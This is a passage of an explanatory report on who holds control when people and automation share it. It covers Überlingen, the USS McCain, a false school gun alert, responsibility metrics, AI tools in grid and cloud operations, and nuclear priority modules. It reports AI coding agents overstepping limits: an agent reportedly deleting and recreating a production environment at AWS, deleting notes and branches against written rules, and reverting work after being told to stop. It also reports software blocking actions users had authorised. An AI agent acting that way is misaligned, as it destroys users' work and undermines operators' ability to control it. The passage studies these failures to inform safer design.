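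A wrong response is rarely as dangerous as it was at Überlingen, because in 84 per cent of the encounters only one of the two aircraft received an order. The new rule established who has authority but did not ensure that crews obey, so engineers have also modified TCAS to handle crews who disobey. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that a modification developed before the collision would have reversed one of the orders at Überlingen, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had followed the reversal. The version of TCAS published in 2008 allows more of these reversals.

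### Who had the wheel on the USS John S. McCain?

The crew of the US destroyer John S. McCain agreed about who should steer, but the ship's consoles assigned steering control to someone else. The confusion was between people at different stations, and no AI was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Navy investigated the accident.

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, as the ship approached Singapore, one sailor was handling both the steering and the engine throttles at the helm. The captain saw him struggling and ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take the throttles. While transferring them on the touchscreens, the crew also moved the steering to the second console without realising it.

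When steering control moved to the next console, the rudder returned to center. The helmsman had been holding course with a few degrees of right rudder, so the ship began to turn left. He reported that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but the second sailor, at the next console, did not know that he had control of it.

The throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts could also work separately. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left shaft. The right one stayed at the old speed for more than a minute, which turned the ship further left. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer crossed the path of the tanker Alnic MC and the two collided, killing ten sailors.

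The steering was in a backup mode that let crew at one console take control from another console without its operator's consent. The NTSB listed this as a contributing cause but mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasises that touchscreen menus hid the steering and throttle controls, though it also mentions poor training.

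Goedicke and colleagues propose physical controls that move, resist or retract to show what the system is doing, though so far the idea is a design concept with a few early prototypes. With a wheel that locked when another console took the steering, the helmsman might have understood within seconds what had happened. Replacing a touchscreen with an ordinary wheel would not be enough, since a wheel looks the same whether or not it steers.

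Plants have the same weakness wherever someone can control a pump from two places. If a technician turns a switch beside the pump from "remote" to "local", the button in the control room stops working. An operator who doesn't know about the switch will probably report a broken pump, just as the helmsman reported broken steering.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software that searches camera images for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff checked the image, saw there was no gun and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Police still came, handcuffed a student and searched him. He told reporters that he had been holding a bag of crisps, and that officers had pointed guns at him and made him kneel.

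According to the school district, the principal had missed the cancellation. She reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station for support. The software's maker, Omnilert, said the process had worked as intended because the software had flagged a possible gun for people to check. This was true of the review itself, in which a person correctly overruled the AI, as advocates of human oversight want.

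But the reviewers had authority only over the alert's status in the software. Changing it did not stop anyone who had already seen the alert from calling the police. Any one recipient could start a response, so stopping it required everyone who had received the alert to learn that it was false. If five people receive an alert and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the cancellation, the chance that all five notice is only 59 per cent.

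It is better to send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, require each of them to confirm it, and make one named person responsible for telling the police than to forbid staff to call the police without permission, since a reviewer may also wrongly cancel a real alert. The same applies when a control room sends a field crew to close a valve and then finds that the alarm was false, because clearing the alarm on the screen does not recall the crew.

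### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of a technical system they had little control over. One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Goedicke and colleagues, who cite her work, stress that responsibility often passes to operators only at the moment of failure, without the tools they need to intervene.

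The Zurich controller was in a similar position. He had noticed the conflict late and given one of the two fatal orders, but other people had decided to leave him alone at two desks, without telephones or a visual warning. In February 2004, three months before the BFU's report came out, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

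Elish's idea is a useful warning, but judging whether people blamed an operator too much in a particular case requires knowing how much control the operator really had.

### Measuring an operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate this. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, measures how much an operator adds to a decision beyond what the automation has already determined. In Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, the formula for a simple alert system is

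responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the automation's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about what the operator will do. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the automation's output. The result is 0 if the operator always does what the alert indicates and 1 if the operator's action is unrelated to the alert.

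Suppose an alarm is on during half of an operator's checks, and the operator acts in line with it 90 per cent of the time, whether it is on or off. H(X) is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47 per cent, although operator and alarm disagree only one time in ten. The formula would give the same result if the operator disagreed at random, because it measures how far the operator's actions depart from the automation's indications, not whether the departures help.

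Douer and colleagues applied the model to the control room of an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing it then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can go and look inside first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container really is empty.

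Each container runs out 4.8 times a day, so in a month of 27 working days the control room receives 3,888 true alerts and one false one. The operators estimated that, without the sensor, they could correctly judge whether a container was empty 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the chance that the alert is false is therefore about 0.2 per cent. Flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels and inspecting costs 748, so obeying every alert is cheaper. The automation then fully determines what the operator does, and the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

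The margin is large. Inspection is worthwhile only when the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 per cent. Doubt alone would justify an inspection only if the operators' own judgement were right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In one, an operator flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, losing 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control room operator among the five thought this person had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. A shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. In another incident, the operator went to check the container and found it empty. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

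Douer and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to assign more responsibility to others than to oneself. They acknowledge that the answers are anecdotal, and one person in each job is too few to establish a tendency. But the answers show how an operator can be blamed both for trusting an alert and for doubting one.

The zero describes the best policy over thousands of alerts, based on an average figure for the operators' judgement. A full container normally lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew that it had been filled half an hour earlier would have had strong reason to doubt this alert. The supervisor knew but was out of the room, and the operator apparently did not know. The dairy's software could have caught the error with almost no effort if it had compared each alert with the time of the last filling. After such a loss, it is therefore more useful to ask why nobody had built in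 that check.

### Answering in law

A lawyer might object that somebody has to be answerable, whatever result the formula gives. People who are harmed need compensation, and companies need a reason to prevent the next accident. An operator who expects no consequences may also stop paying attention. If a share of zero meant that nobody was liable, companies could escape liability by automating more.

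The objection is sound, but it does not count against the measure. Douer and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility, which the model calculates, from job duties and legal liability. A company can owe compensation for ruined milk or a lost aircraft even if its operator's share of causal responsibility was zero. That share is relevant only to whether punishing the operator would be fair or would prevent anything. When it is close to zero, investigators should look harder at the people who chose the sensors, staffing and procedures, as the Swiss court did after Überlingen.

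A high score would be an unwise goal, although Douer and colleagues suggest that the measure could also show how much meaningful control a person has. If the dairy removed the sensors, its operators' share of responsibility for their decisions would rise to 100 per cent, but they would ruin far more milk.

The rules for TCAS offer a better model because they tie responsibility to choices that people actually make. Under an FAA circular in force at the time of the Überlingen collision, crews who did not respond to a TCAS order took on responsibility for the safety of the flight themselves. ICAO's rules relieved the controller of responsibility for separation while a crew followed such an order. These rules can fail when the message doesn't get through, but they at least establish beforehand what people will have to answer for.

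The dairy could similarly state in writing that an operator who follows an alert is not at fault unless the log shows that someone filled the container within the past two hours. In that case, the operator must check before following the alert. This rule would protect an operator who trusted a normally reliable sensor. It would also give the supervisor a good reason to record each filling before leaving the room.

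## AI agents with permission to act

At the Israeli dairy, a sensor could indicate that a container was empty, but only the operator could flush it. An AI agent may be able to do both. Companies use the word "agent" both for software that only writes reports and for software that changes equipment, so the word doesn't show whether a system can act. As of December 2026, the AI tools that grid operators describe in public mostly give advice. But controllers trained with machine learning run some industrial equipment directly, and agents built on language models have gained wide permissions in software and cloud operations.

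### Advice in grid control rooms

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, uses an AI tool to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. It developed the tool with the software company OATI. Latitude Media reported that in July 2025 operators were testing each of the tool's four agents separately. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote at the pilot stage, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. By the time of a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, the tool was in daily use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells the tool.

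More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing them, or about three and a half minutes on each. Each night, the software analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, about one second each, and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. The reviewers make the final decision, but checking 500 results for one minute each would take more than eight hours, so they will probably look hardest at whatever the software has flagged. If so, their authority protects against false alarms better than against problems the software missed. When someone at the conference asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI's results with those of established methods. Khuhro gives no figures from such a comparison.

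The Dutch grid operator TenneT has put an advisory tool called GridOptions in its control room. It suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours by opening or closing substation switches to reroute power. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people make and carry out all the decisions. The tool's eight users, all senior operators, gave it a moderate trust score of 69 out of 100, and the three who also rated its usability gave it 92. The researchers did not test how operators would respond to a poor suggestion, which matters more for safety than ease of use.

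According to *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), GridOptions calculates the power flows for many possible switch settings, keeps those that stay free of congestion for long enough, and searches for good sequences of them through the day. TenneT's researchers call it AI, but it is closer to a route planner than to a learned model, so it is not an AI agent in the sense used here.

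Operators judge each plan on four measures: how heavily it loads the worst-affected line if any one piece of equipment fails, how much it splits up the substations, how often it requires switching, and how long the grid stays out of its normal arrangement. Groeneveld and colleagues developed a method that finds every plan, within set limits, that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. On a very congested day, it found plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search (one that repeatedly varies and selects candidate plans) had missed. They did not compare their method with GridOptions. Still, an operator with full authority to choose from a list is unlikely to choose a plan the software left off.

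The calculation also covers only overloaded lines. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a plan that causes no overloads may still be unsafe for other reasons, including its effect on voltage. A tool that checked only for overloads would not have alerted Spain's operators that connecting more lines would raise the voltage.

Other American projects are at earlier stages. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presented an alarm assistant called aLLarMa in March. Operators can ask it questions in plain English, such as which alarms keep switching on and off, and it had recently begun to suggest basic actions. The public version covered a single substation. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, an undated article, describes a "co-pilot" in which language models coordinate specialised agents while established engineering software does the calculations. Its developers tested it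 on standard grid models, using language models from 2025.

*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presented a third project, eGridGPT, in June 2026, when it included an alarm dashboard that ran on local computers. The paper lists several obstacles to using AI in control rooms, including the lack of training data, emergencies that the AI has never seen, and whether AI follows the grid operator certification run by NERC, the North American reliability body. That certificate shows that a person has the knowledge to go with the authority. Writing a recommendation doesn't require one, but an AI agent that switched lines by itself would be doing a certified operator's job.

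These projects are fairly typical. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found that 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had software for rerouting power that was partly developed and operational. In most cases a support team ran the simulations and then advised the operators. NESO estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, likewise found that the first AI tools in grid control rooms still only assisted operators.

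### Learned controllers that run equipment

In industry, learned controllers have acted without an operator's approval for years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators applied them. In August 2018 it announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the commands before carrying them out, and operators could leave AI mode at any time.

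In early 2022, the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller run a distillation process for 35 days. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. Also in 2022, DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported that a learned controller had cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent in trials at two other sites. In late 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its controllers were working together on part of an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

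Suppose a learned controller on the tank can only set the inlet valve between 30 and 50 per cent, and can move it by no more than one percentage point a minute. Before switching the controller on, engineers can work out the fastest the level could rise, but they cannot do this for a language-model agent that is allowed to write its own commands.

### Agents on call

Engineers in a cloud company's operations centre do much the same job as plant operators. They watch for alarms and keep services running by changing settings, restarting machines or releasing corrected software. One of them is usually on call, day and night, to respond to incidents.

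Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an undated account by an engineer at the AI company, describes an agent that has taken over much of the on-call work for the systems that build and test Anthropic's software. The agent reads the alerts, investigates the cause, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running. The agent traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and found that it would be safe to switch off. The engineer asked a colleague to switch it off, and the agent checked the result.

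Most of the first agent's fixes are proposed code changes, which the engineer on call reviews and releases. A separate agent has more freedom. It holds the engineer's permissions and gradually turns new features up or down while watching for trouble. Even the first agent has some authority, because it applies written criteria to decide whether to wake someone for an alert or wait until morning. If it wrongly decides to wait, nobody will be there to overrule it.

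Anthropic sells the AI model that this agent uses, and its figures measure speed, not how often the agent's first analysis was right. According to the account, the agent is sometimes wrong at first, and engineers then have to redirect it.

*AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reported on 2 December that the start-up NeuBird had launched a product that puts an agent in charge of an incident and brings people in when it needs their judgement. A NeuBird executive said that it could roll out a security fix in seconds, with the customer's approvals. No one can review a change properly in seconds, so at that speed the approval would have to be a general policy the customer had agreed to beforehand.

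### The Amazon outage of December 2025

Press reports have linked at least one cloud outage to an AI agent's actions, a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. According to The Decoder, which relayed a February 2026 Financial Times article, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, to make certain changes to a system used by customers. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters an outage in a cost-management feature.

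Amazon rejects the explanation and blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It calls the interruption brief and says no customers contacted it about it. Only one service in one region stopped working, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* places that region in mainland China. Amazon also called the Financial Times's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

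The two accounts agree more than the dispute over blame suggests. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. These permissions made it possible to delete the environment, and if the press account is right, the agent chose to do so.

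Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same, but permissions designed for people rely partly on their judgement. An experienced engineer may have permission to delete a working system for years and never consider doing so to make a small change. Giving an agent the same permissions removes that informal safeguard, unless the agent is equally reluctant. Amazon seems to have seen some need to replace it, because it made a colleague's review mandatory for access to working systems. Later in 2026, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported an instruction that junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

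### How people lose control of coding agents

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, November 2026) examines such failures more closely. Yan, an independent researcher, retrieved 1,161 public problem reports about the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). These agents write software and run commands on a person's computer, so they can also delete files or publish unfinished work. Yan screened 106 of the reports for inclusion and reconstructed 30 episodes from those that qualified.

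For each episode, Yan compared the limit that the person had relied on with what the software enforced.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control existed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it | 17 | A mode for sharing the screen switched off a user's safety checks for three days |
| The person relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletions, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
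| The person did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved changes |
| An enforced control failed, although the person had understood it correctly | 3 | A schedule with a limit of 17 runs started 116 |

More reliable controls would have prevented only the three failures in which the person understood the control but it did not work. In one of these, a developer had written rules against dangerous commands, and the product listed 14 of them as active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch of the project (a separate line of work). Another contributor reproduced the fault. The figure of 116 runs, by contrast, comes only from a user's check of the logs.

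The people in the 17 episodes needed to know where their controls applied. Poor visibility also caused the opposite problem in three of the 30 episodes, where the software blocked an action that the person had clearly authorised. Some users got only the message "blocked by policy", with no rule to look up and no way to approve the action. In a plant, a block like this could stop an agent from carrying out an urgent and correct order.

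People noticed the problem during the agent's action in 9 episodes, soon afterwards in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. No report described anyone noticing before the action began. This is partly because Yan only included cases in which an action, or a change in the agent's control state, had real consequences, and someone who stopped a bad plan in time would have had little to report.

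People who tried to step in contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In the other 8, the person did not try or the outcome is unknown.

The numbers describe only these 30 episodes and cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. Yan favoured well-documented cases, did all the classification alone, and skipped a planned check of its consistency. New kinds of fault were still appearing when Yan stopped reading. The episodes also come from people writing software, who often had saved copies of their work, while a control room operator cannot reverse physical damage such as a burst vessel by restoring a backup. However, plants have protection systems that work whatever the agent does, and few of these users had any. The study is most useful for showing how control can fail, and the same mechanisms could occur in a plant if its agents had similar permissions.

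### Instructions, routes and retries

Older automation generally has its limits built in. On the tank, a switch closes the inlet valve when the level reaches 95 per cent. Someone setting up a language-model agent could instead write "never let the level go above 95 per cent". This limit works only if the agent reads, understands and follows the sentence, though it may look as firm as the switch on a settings page. The user who lost thousands of notes had put several conditions into one message without punctuation, and another user pointed out that the agent could have misread it. A switch can't misread an instruction, but it can fail in other ways, as the one at Buncefield did.

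An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. The tank's level rises if the inlet opens or the outlet closes, and a rule about the inlet valve covers only the first. A rule about the level covers both, which is a good reason to set limits on the process as well as on particular commands. In one of Yan's cases, the limit depended on the route. A user had put safety rules in one part of a project, but the software loaded them only when the agent opened files with a particular tool. The agent used a different tool, and a corrupted file had reached the backups by the time the user noticed.

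An agent that retries its actions can bring back the dual interventions described earlier. Suppose an operator closes a tank's inlet valve so that a technician can work on the pipe, while an agent still has the goal of keeping the level at 60 per cent. As the level falls, the agent opens the valve again. An ordinary controller left in automatic would do the same. But the controller can only move the valve, whereas the agent may start a pump on another line if it finds the valve locked. The operator therefore has to suspend the agent's goal as well as undo its action.

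An agent may also repeat an action that has already succeeded. In one of Yan's episodes, one part of the software reported an error although another had completed the change, and a retry created duplicate work. If an agent pumps 100 cubic metres into a tank, receives a false error message and tries again, the tank gets 200. Yan recommends marking retried changes so that they cannot duplicate work. In a plant, each transfer could carry its own number, and the pump's controller would reject any transfer whose number had already been used.

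### What a stop command has to reach

Stopping a simple controller ends its influence at once, except that the valve stays where the controller left it. An agent, however, may have handed part of its plan to other software, which can keep running after the agent stops. Suppose an agent is making room in a tank for a morning delivery. At 22:00 it lowers the level setpoint from 60 to 40 per cent and instructs a scheduling program to open the delivery valve at 05:00 and restore the setpoint at 07:00. At 23:00 the operator hears that the delivery is cancelled and stops the agent. If the stop command reaches only the agent, the scheduler still opens the delivery valve at 05:00, even though the delivery pipe may be empty.

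A November 2026 guest column in Water Online states the requirement in its title, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. But cancelling everything can also cause trouble. In the example, it would also cancel the return to 60 per cent, leaving the tank at 40 per cent until someone noticed. The operator needs a list of what the agent has finished, what is still under way and what the stop has cancelled, and then has to decide whether to reverse the finished part.

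Yan describes several stops that failed. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but then tried to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Another user stopped a stalled process, but the next message to the agent restarted it. Yan concludes that a stop should leave the system in a lasting, visible state. In a plant, the safest design would probably forbid the agent from cleaning up after a stop unless the operator asks it to, since the agent may be wrong about which state is safe.

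### Should an agent respond first?

Software engineers disagree about how much of this risk to accept. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should be the first to respond to incidents, an idea he is building a company on. He says companies set their alarms to go off rarely because every alarm takes an engineer's attention. An agent could investigate thousands of weak signals that nobody has time for, fix what it can, and call a person only when it meets something new. Though some fixes would be automatic, he wants investigations to end in a proposed fix, with evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject.

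Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but worries that when an incident is too complex for them, they will fail to recognise their limits, try a fix and make things worse. The people who arrive late then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, and may end up "fighting the agents" as the agents keep trying to fix it. Hochstein was partly responding to an OpenAI talk about agents whose unexpected behaviour had led to security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

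They disagree largely about whether an agent can recognise when it can't handle a situation. Tane's plan depends on this, because the agent decides when to call for help. This would be hard for people too. The operators at Three Mile Island did not recognise for more than two hours that their diagnosis was wrong, and an agent can make many more changes in that time than a person can.

Rare failures can outweigh frequent successes. Suppose agents fix 95 incidents out of 100 and save half an hour on each, but make the other five worse and add ten hours to each. They save 47.5 hours and add 50. If they fixed 96 and made four worse, they would save eight hours overall. The result depends heavily on these figures, and neither Tane nor Hochstein provides real ones.

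Beth Adele Long, of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, would let agents investigate during an incident but not change anything. She says in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), a collection of conference answers, that any permission powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without having to undo "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed". (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the job of keeping online services running.) Papapanagiotou (2025) proposed a slightly looser arrangement at an engineers' conference, in which agents can only read data by default and a person confirms each change after seeing a preview.

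Long's position still allows the main savings that Anthropic's engineer reports, which come from the agent's investigation and require no power to change anything. A read-only agent can still mislead people, and Long warns that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it. But the agent's mistakes affect the system only if a person acts on them.

The case for letting an agent act alone is strongest for a routine fault at night, when the fix is easy to reverse and waking someone would do more harm than an occasional mistake. Speed is a weaker argument in a control room. Anthropic's agent takes a median of 14 minutes to post its first analysis, which is far too long for an emergency like Spain's. In slower emergencies, a person often has time to approve the agent's proposal.

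Tane suggests that teams begin cautiously by giving an agent read-only access, having it investigate one frequent alert, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This is a sensible test of how the agent handles common problems. But if an incident of the kind Hochstein fears happens once a year, a two-week trial has about a 4 per cent chance of including one.

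## Priority rules built into equipment

Hochstein's description of people "fighting the agents" assumes that both can command the same equipment on equal terms. Plants often prevent this with a priority rule built into the equipment. A device between the command sources and the actuator ranks the commands and passes on only one, even if nobody in the control room knows that there is a conflict.

### The nuclear priority module

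Nuclear plants have some of the strictest priority rules. Their valves and pumps often take commands from both a protection system and the ordinary control system. A small electronic unit called a priority module determines which command takes effect. It sits just before the switchgear that powers the valve or pump. Under the NRC's *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), guidance for reviewing digital control systems, a command from safety equipment to move a device to its safe state must override all other commands. The NRC incorporated this guidance into a broader regulatory guide in July 2023, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*.

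Each source typically has two inputs to the module, one for "open" and one for "close", and the module sends a single command to the valve. *Interface Module for a Controlled Component* (Bednar, Cook and colleagues, 2007), a patent by the reactor company Westinghouse, adds a signal that shows each source when something has blocked its commands. A similar signal could have helped the helmsman of the USS John S. McCain, who thought the steering had failed when another console had taken control of it.

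The logic is simple enough to test completely. Two sources with two inputs each give 16 combinations, three give 64 and four give 256. Under the NRC guidance, designers should test every combination, and every sequence if the module's response depends on past commands, or justify what they leave out. If the module also handles signals from a backup protection system, its logic should not run in the main system's software, because one software fault could then disable both systems.

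The module also needs a defined response to its own failure. A draft of the later guide, the NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), describes a watchdog timer for safety equipment that contains a processor. If the processor locks up, the timer independently puts the outputs into a state the designers chose as safe.

### Ranking by source or by direction

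Bednar and colleagues describe two ways to rank commands from automatic systems. One system can have absolute priority over another, or a command in one direction can have priority whichever system sends it. The table applies both rules to a tank's inlet valve whose safe state is closed, and adds an operator as another source of commands. Ranking by source puts the safety system first, then the operator, then the normal controller. Ranking by direction gives any "close" command priority over any "open" command.

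| Safety system | Operator | Normal controller | Result, ranked by source | Result, ranked by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Open | Open | Closes | Closes |
| No command | Close | Open | Closes | Closes |
| No command | Open | Close | Opens | Closes |
| Open | Close | No command | Opens | Closes |
| No command | No command | Open | Opens | Opens |
| No command | No command | No command | Stays put | Stays put |

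Ranking commands by source and ranking them by direction give different results only when a higher-ranking source sends "open" and a lower-ranking one sends "close". In that case, ranking by source lets the operator overrule a faulty controller, but it also lets a faulty safety system hold the valve open when the operator and the controller both send "close". Ranking by direction lets any source close the valve and keep it closed. If each of the three sources sends a false "close" once in ten years, the valve closes wrongly about three times in ten years, and nobody can reopen it until the faulty source withdraws its command.

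The NRC guidance combines the two rules. A safety system's command has the highest priority when it moves the device towards its safe state. The system's command to cancel that action ranks lower, and other sources may override it. Bednar and colleagues write that manual commands typically rank highest, but under the NRC's rule an operator could not open a valve while the safety system was commanding it to close.

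Some devices have no single safe state. The NRC gives the example of an isolation valve in a pipe that carries auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators. The valve may have to open to let cooling water in, or close to seal the containment building. The NRC lets the plant's designers decide which action takes priority, but requires them to explain their reasoning in detail. A state that is safe for one device may also be unsafe for the system around it. In the Iberian blackout, power plants that disconnected because of high voltage pushed the grid's voltage higher still.

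### Why a protective action runs to completion

Designers use a latch to hold a "close" command until the valve has finished moving, even if the signal that triggered it stops. Suppose the tank's valve takes 30 seconds to close, and starts closing when the liquid reaches a switch at 95 per cent. Ten seconds later, a ripple briefly leaves the switch dry. Without the latch, the valve would stop a third of the way closed and start again with the next ripple.

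The NRC guidance requires the priority module to prevent anything outside its own safety division, one of several separate sets of safety equipment, from interrupting a protective action. This protects the action from hasty operators and intermittent signals. The Westinghouse module can also keep a motor-driven valve from reversing halfway by blocking opposite commands until the valve has finished moving.

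The NRC guidance allows a reset of the safety system from an ordinary workstation only if the system can automatically determine that it has achieved its purpose. If an operator has to judge this, the operator must use the safety system's own controls, because an ordinary workstation offers no protection against an accidental or mistaken reset.

It is harder to tell when a pump has finished its job than when a valve has finished closing. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps had started correctly and were running when an operator cut them back, so a rule that protected only the start would not have helped. The rule would have had to stop operators from cutting back the pumps until the reactor had enough water, and the plant had no instrument that measured this directly.

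### What GRS found when it tested priority modules

GRS, a German organisation that assesses nuclear safety, tested a commercial priority module called the AV42. *AnTeS-PRIO* (Müller, Piljugin and Shvab, 2025) compares it with a programmable module that GRS had built from small computers and with a computer simulation. All three responded identically to the same 16 combinations of commands from two sources. The higher-ranking source's command always took priority, and "off" overrode "on" if one source sent both together.

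Müller and colleagues then calculated how often whole control systems would be unable to act. The simplest design had two safety subsystems and a normal control system, all sending commands through one priority module. It was unable to act 0.18 per cent of the time, or about 16 hours a year. A simulation of a million years of random faults gave a result that differed from the calculation by about 1 per cent. Faults in the module accounted for more than 99 per cent of the time the system was unable to act, since every command had to pass through it. Removing one of the two safety subsystems increased that time by only about 4 per cent.

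Using several modules greatly reduced the risk, especially when the modules were of different types. With four safety subsystems, a normal control system as backup and four identical modules, the plant was unable to act for about 71 minutes a year. Using two modules of each of two types instead cut this to about 2 minutes, a 32-fold improvement. Without the backup control system, the same change brought less than a twofold improvement, because faults shared by the four safety subsystems then became the main problem.

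The 32-fold figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Müller and colleagues assumed that faults common to all identical parts occurred at 5 per cent of the rate of individual faults, and that different types of module shared no faults. They intended their failure rates to be realistic only within an order of magnitude. They also modelled only failures to act, so the results do not show how often a faulty module would act without a command or let a lower-ranking command through.

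The length of time that faults stay hidden matters too. Müller and colleagues assumed that only a test every six months would find them, so a fault would go unnoticed for three months on average. The output part of the module fails about four times in ten million hours, which makes it unavailable for

4 ÷ 10,000,000 × 2,190 hours = 0.09 per cent of the time.

If a self-test found the fault within seconds and repair took eight hours, as in the model, this would fall to about 0.0003 per cent. The Westinghouse module tests itself about every ten seconds by sending pulses through its "open" and "close" logic that are too short to move the valve, and checking that they reach the output. Bednar and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't catch every fault. Under the NRC guidance, automatic testing must never inhibit the module's safety function, even if the test itself fails.

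### Switching between manual and automatic

Most industrial controllers have a simpler priority rule, in which the valve takes the operator's value in manual mode and the controller's in automatic. The rule makes clear whose command counts, but switching modes can disturb the process if the two values differ.

A controller with a stored correction calculates

command = usual opening + gain × (setpoint − level) + stored correction

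Suppose the valve's usual opening is 40 per cent, the gain is 2 and the level setpoint is 60. In manual, an operator has brought the level down to 50 and left the valve at 30 per cent. If the stored correction is zero, the controller commands 40 + 2 × (60 − 50) + 0, or 60 per cent. The valve would jump from 30 to 60 per cent when the operator switched to automatic.

Bumpless transfer avoids this by working backwards from the valve's present position:

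stored correction = present opening − usual opening − gain × (setpoint − level)

 

Here the stored correction is 30 − 40 − 20 = −30, so the controller's first command is 30 per cent and the valve does not jump. Many controllers keep recalculating the correction while they are in manual, which engineers call output tracking. When control switches from automatic to manual, the manual value starts from the controller's last command.

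A smooth switch from manual to automatic can still undo the operator's work. The level is at 50, 10 points below the setpoint, so if the stored correction grows each minute by half the error, the valve starts opening by about 5 points a minute. Some controllers avoid this by making the setpoint follow the level while in manual. The controller then holds the level at 50, which will surprise an operator who expected it to return to 60. The screen should show this setting because it determines whether the controller holds the current level or returns to the earlier setpoint.

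Anti-windup protection uses a similar calculation when an operator holds the valve against a controller that is still in automatic. The simplest version stops the stored correction from growing once the command reaches its limit. A better one also feeds back the valve's actual opening:

change in stored correction per minute = 0.5 × error + (actual opening − command) ÷ T

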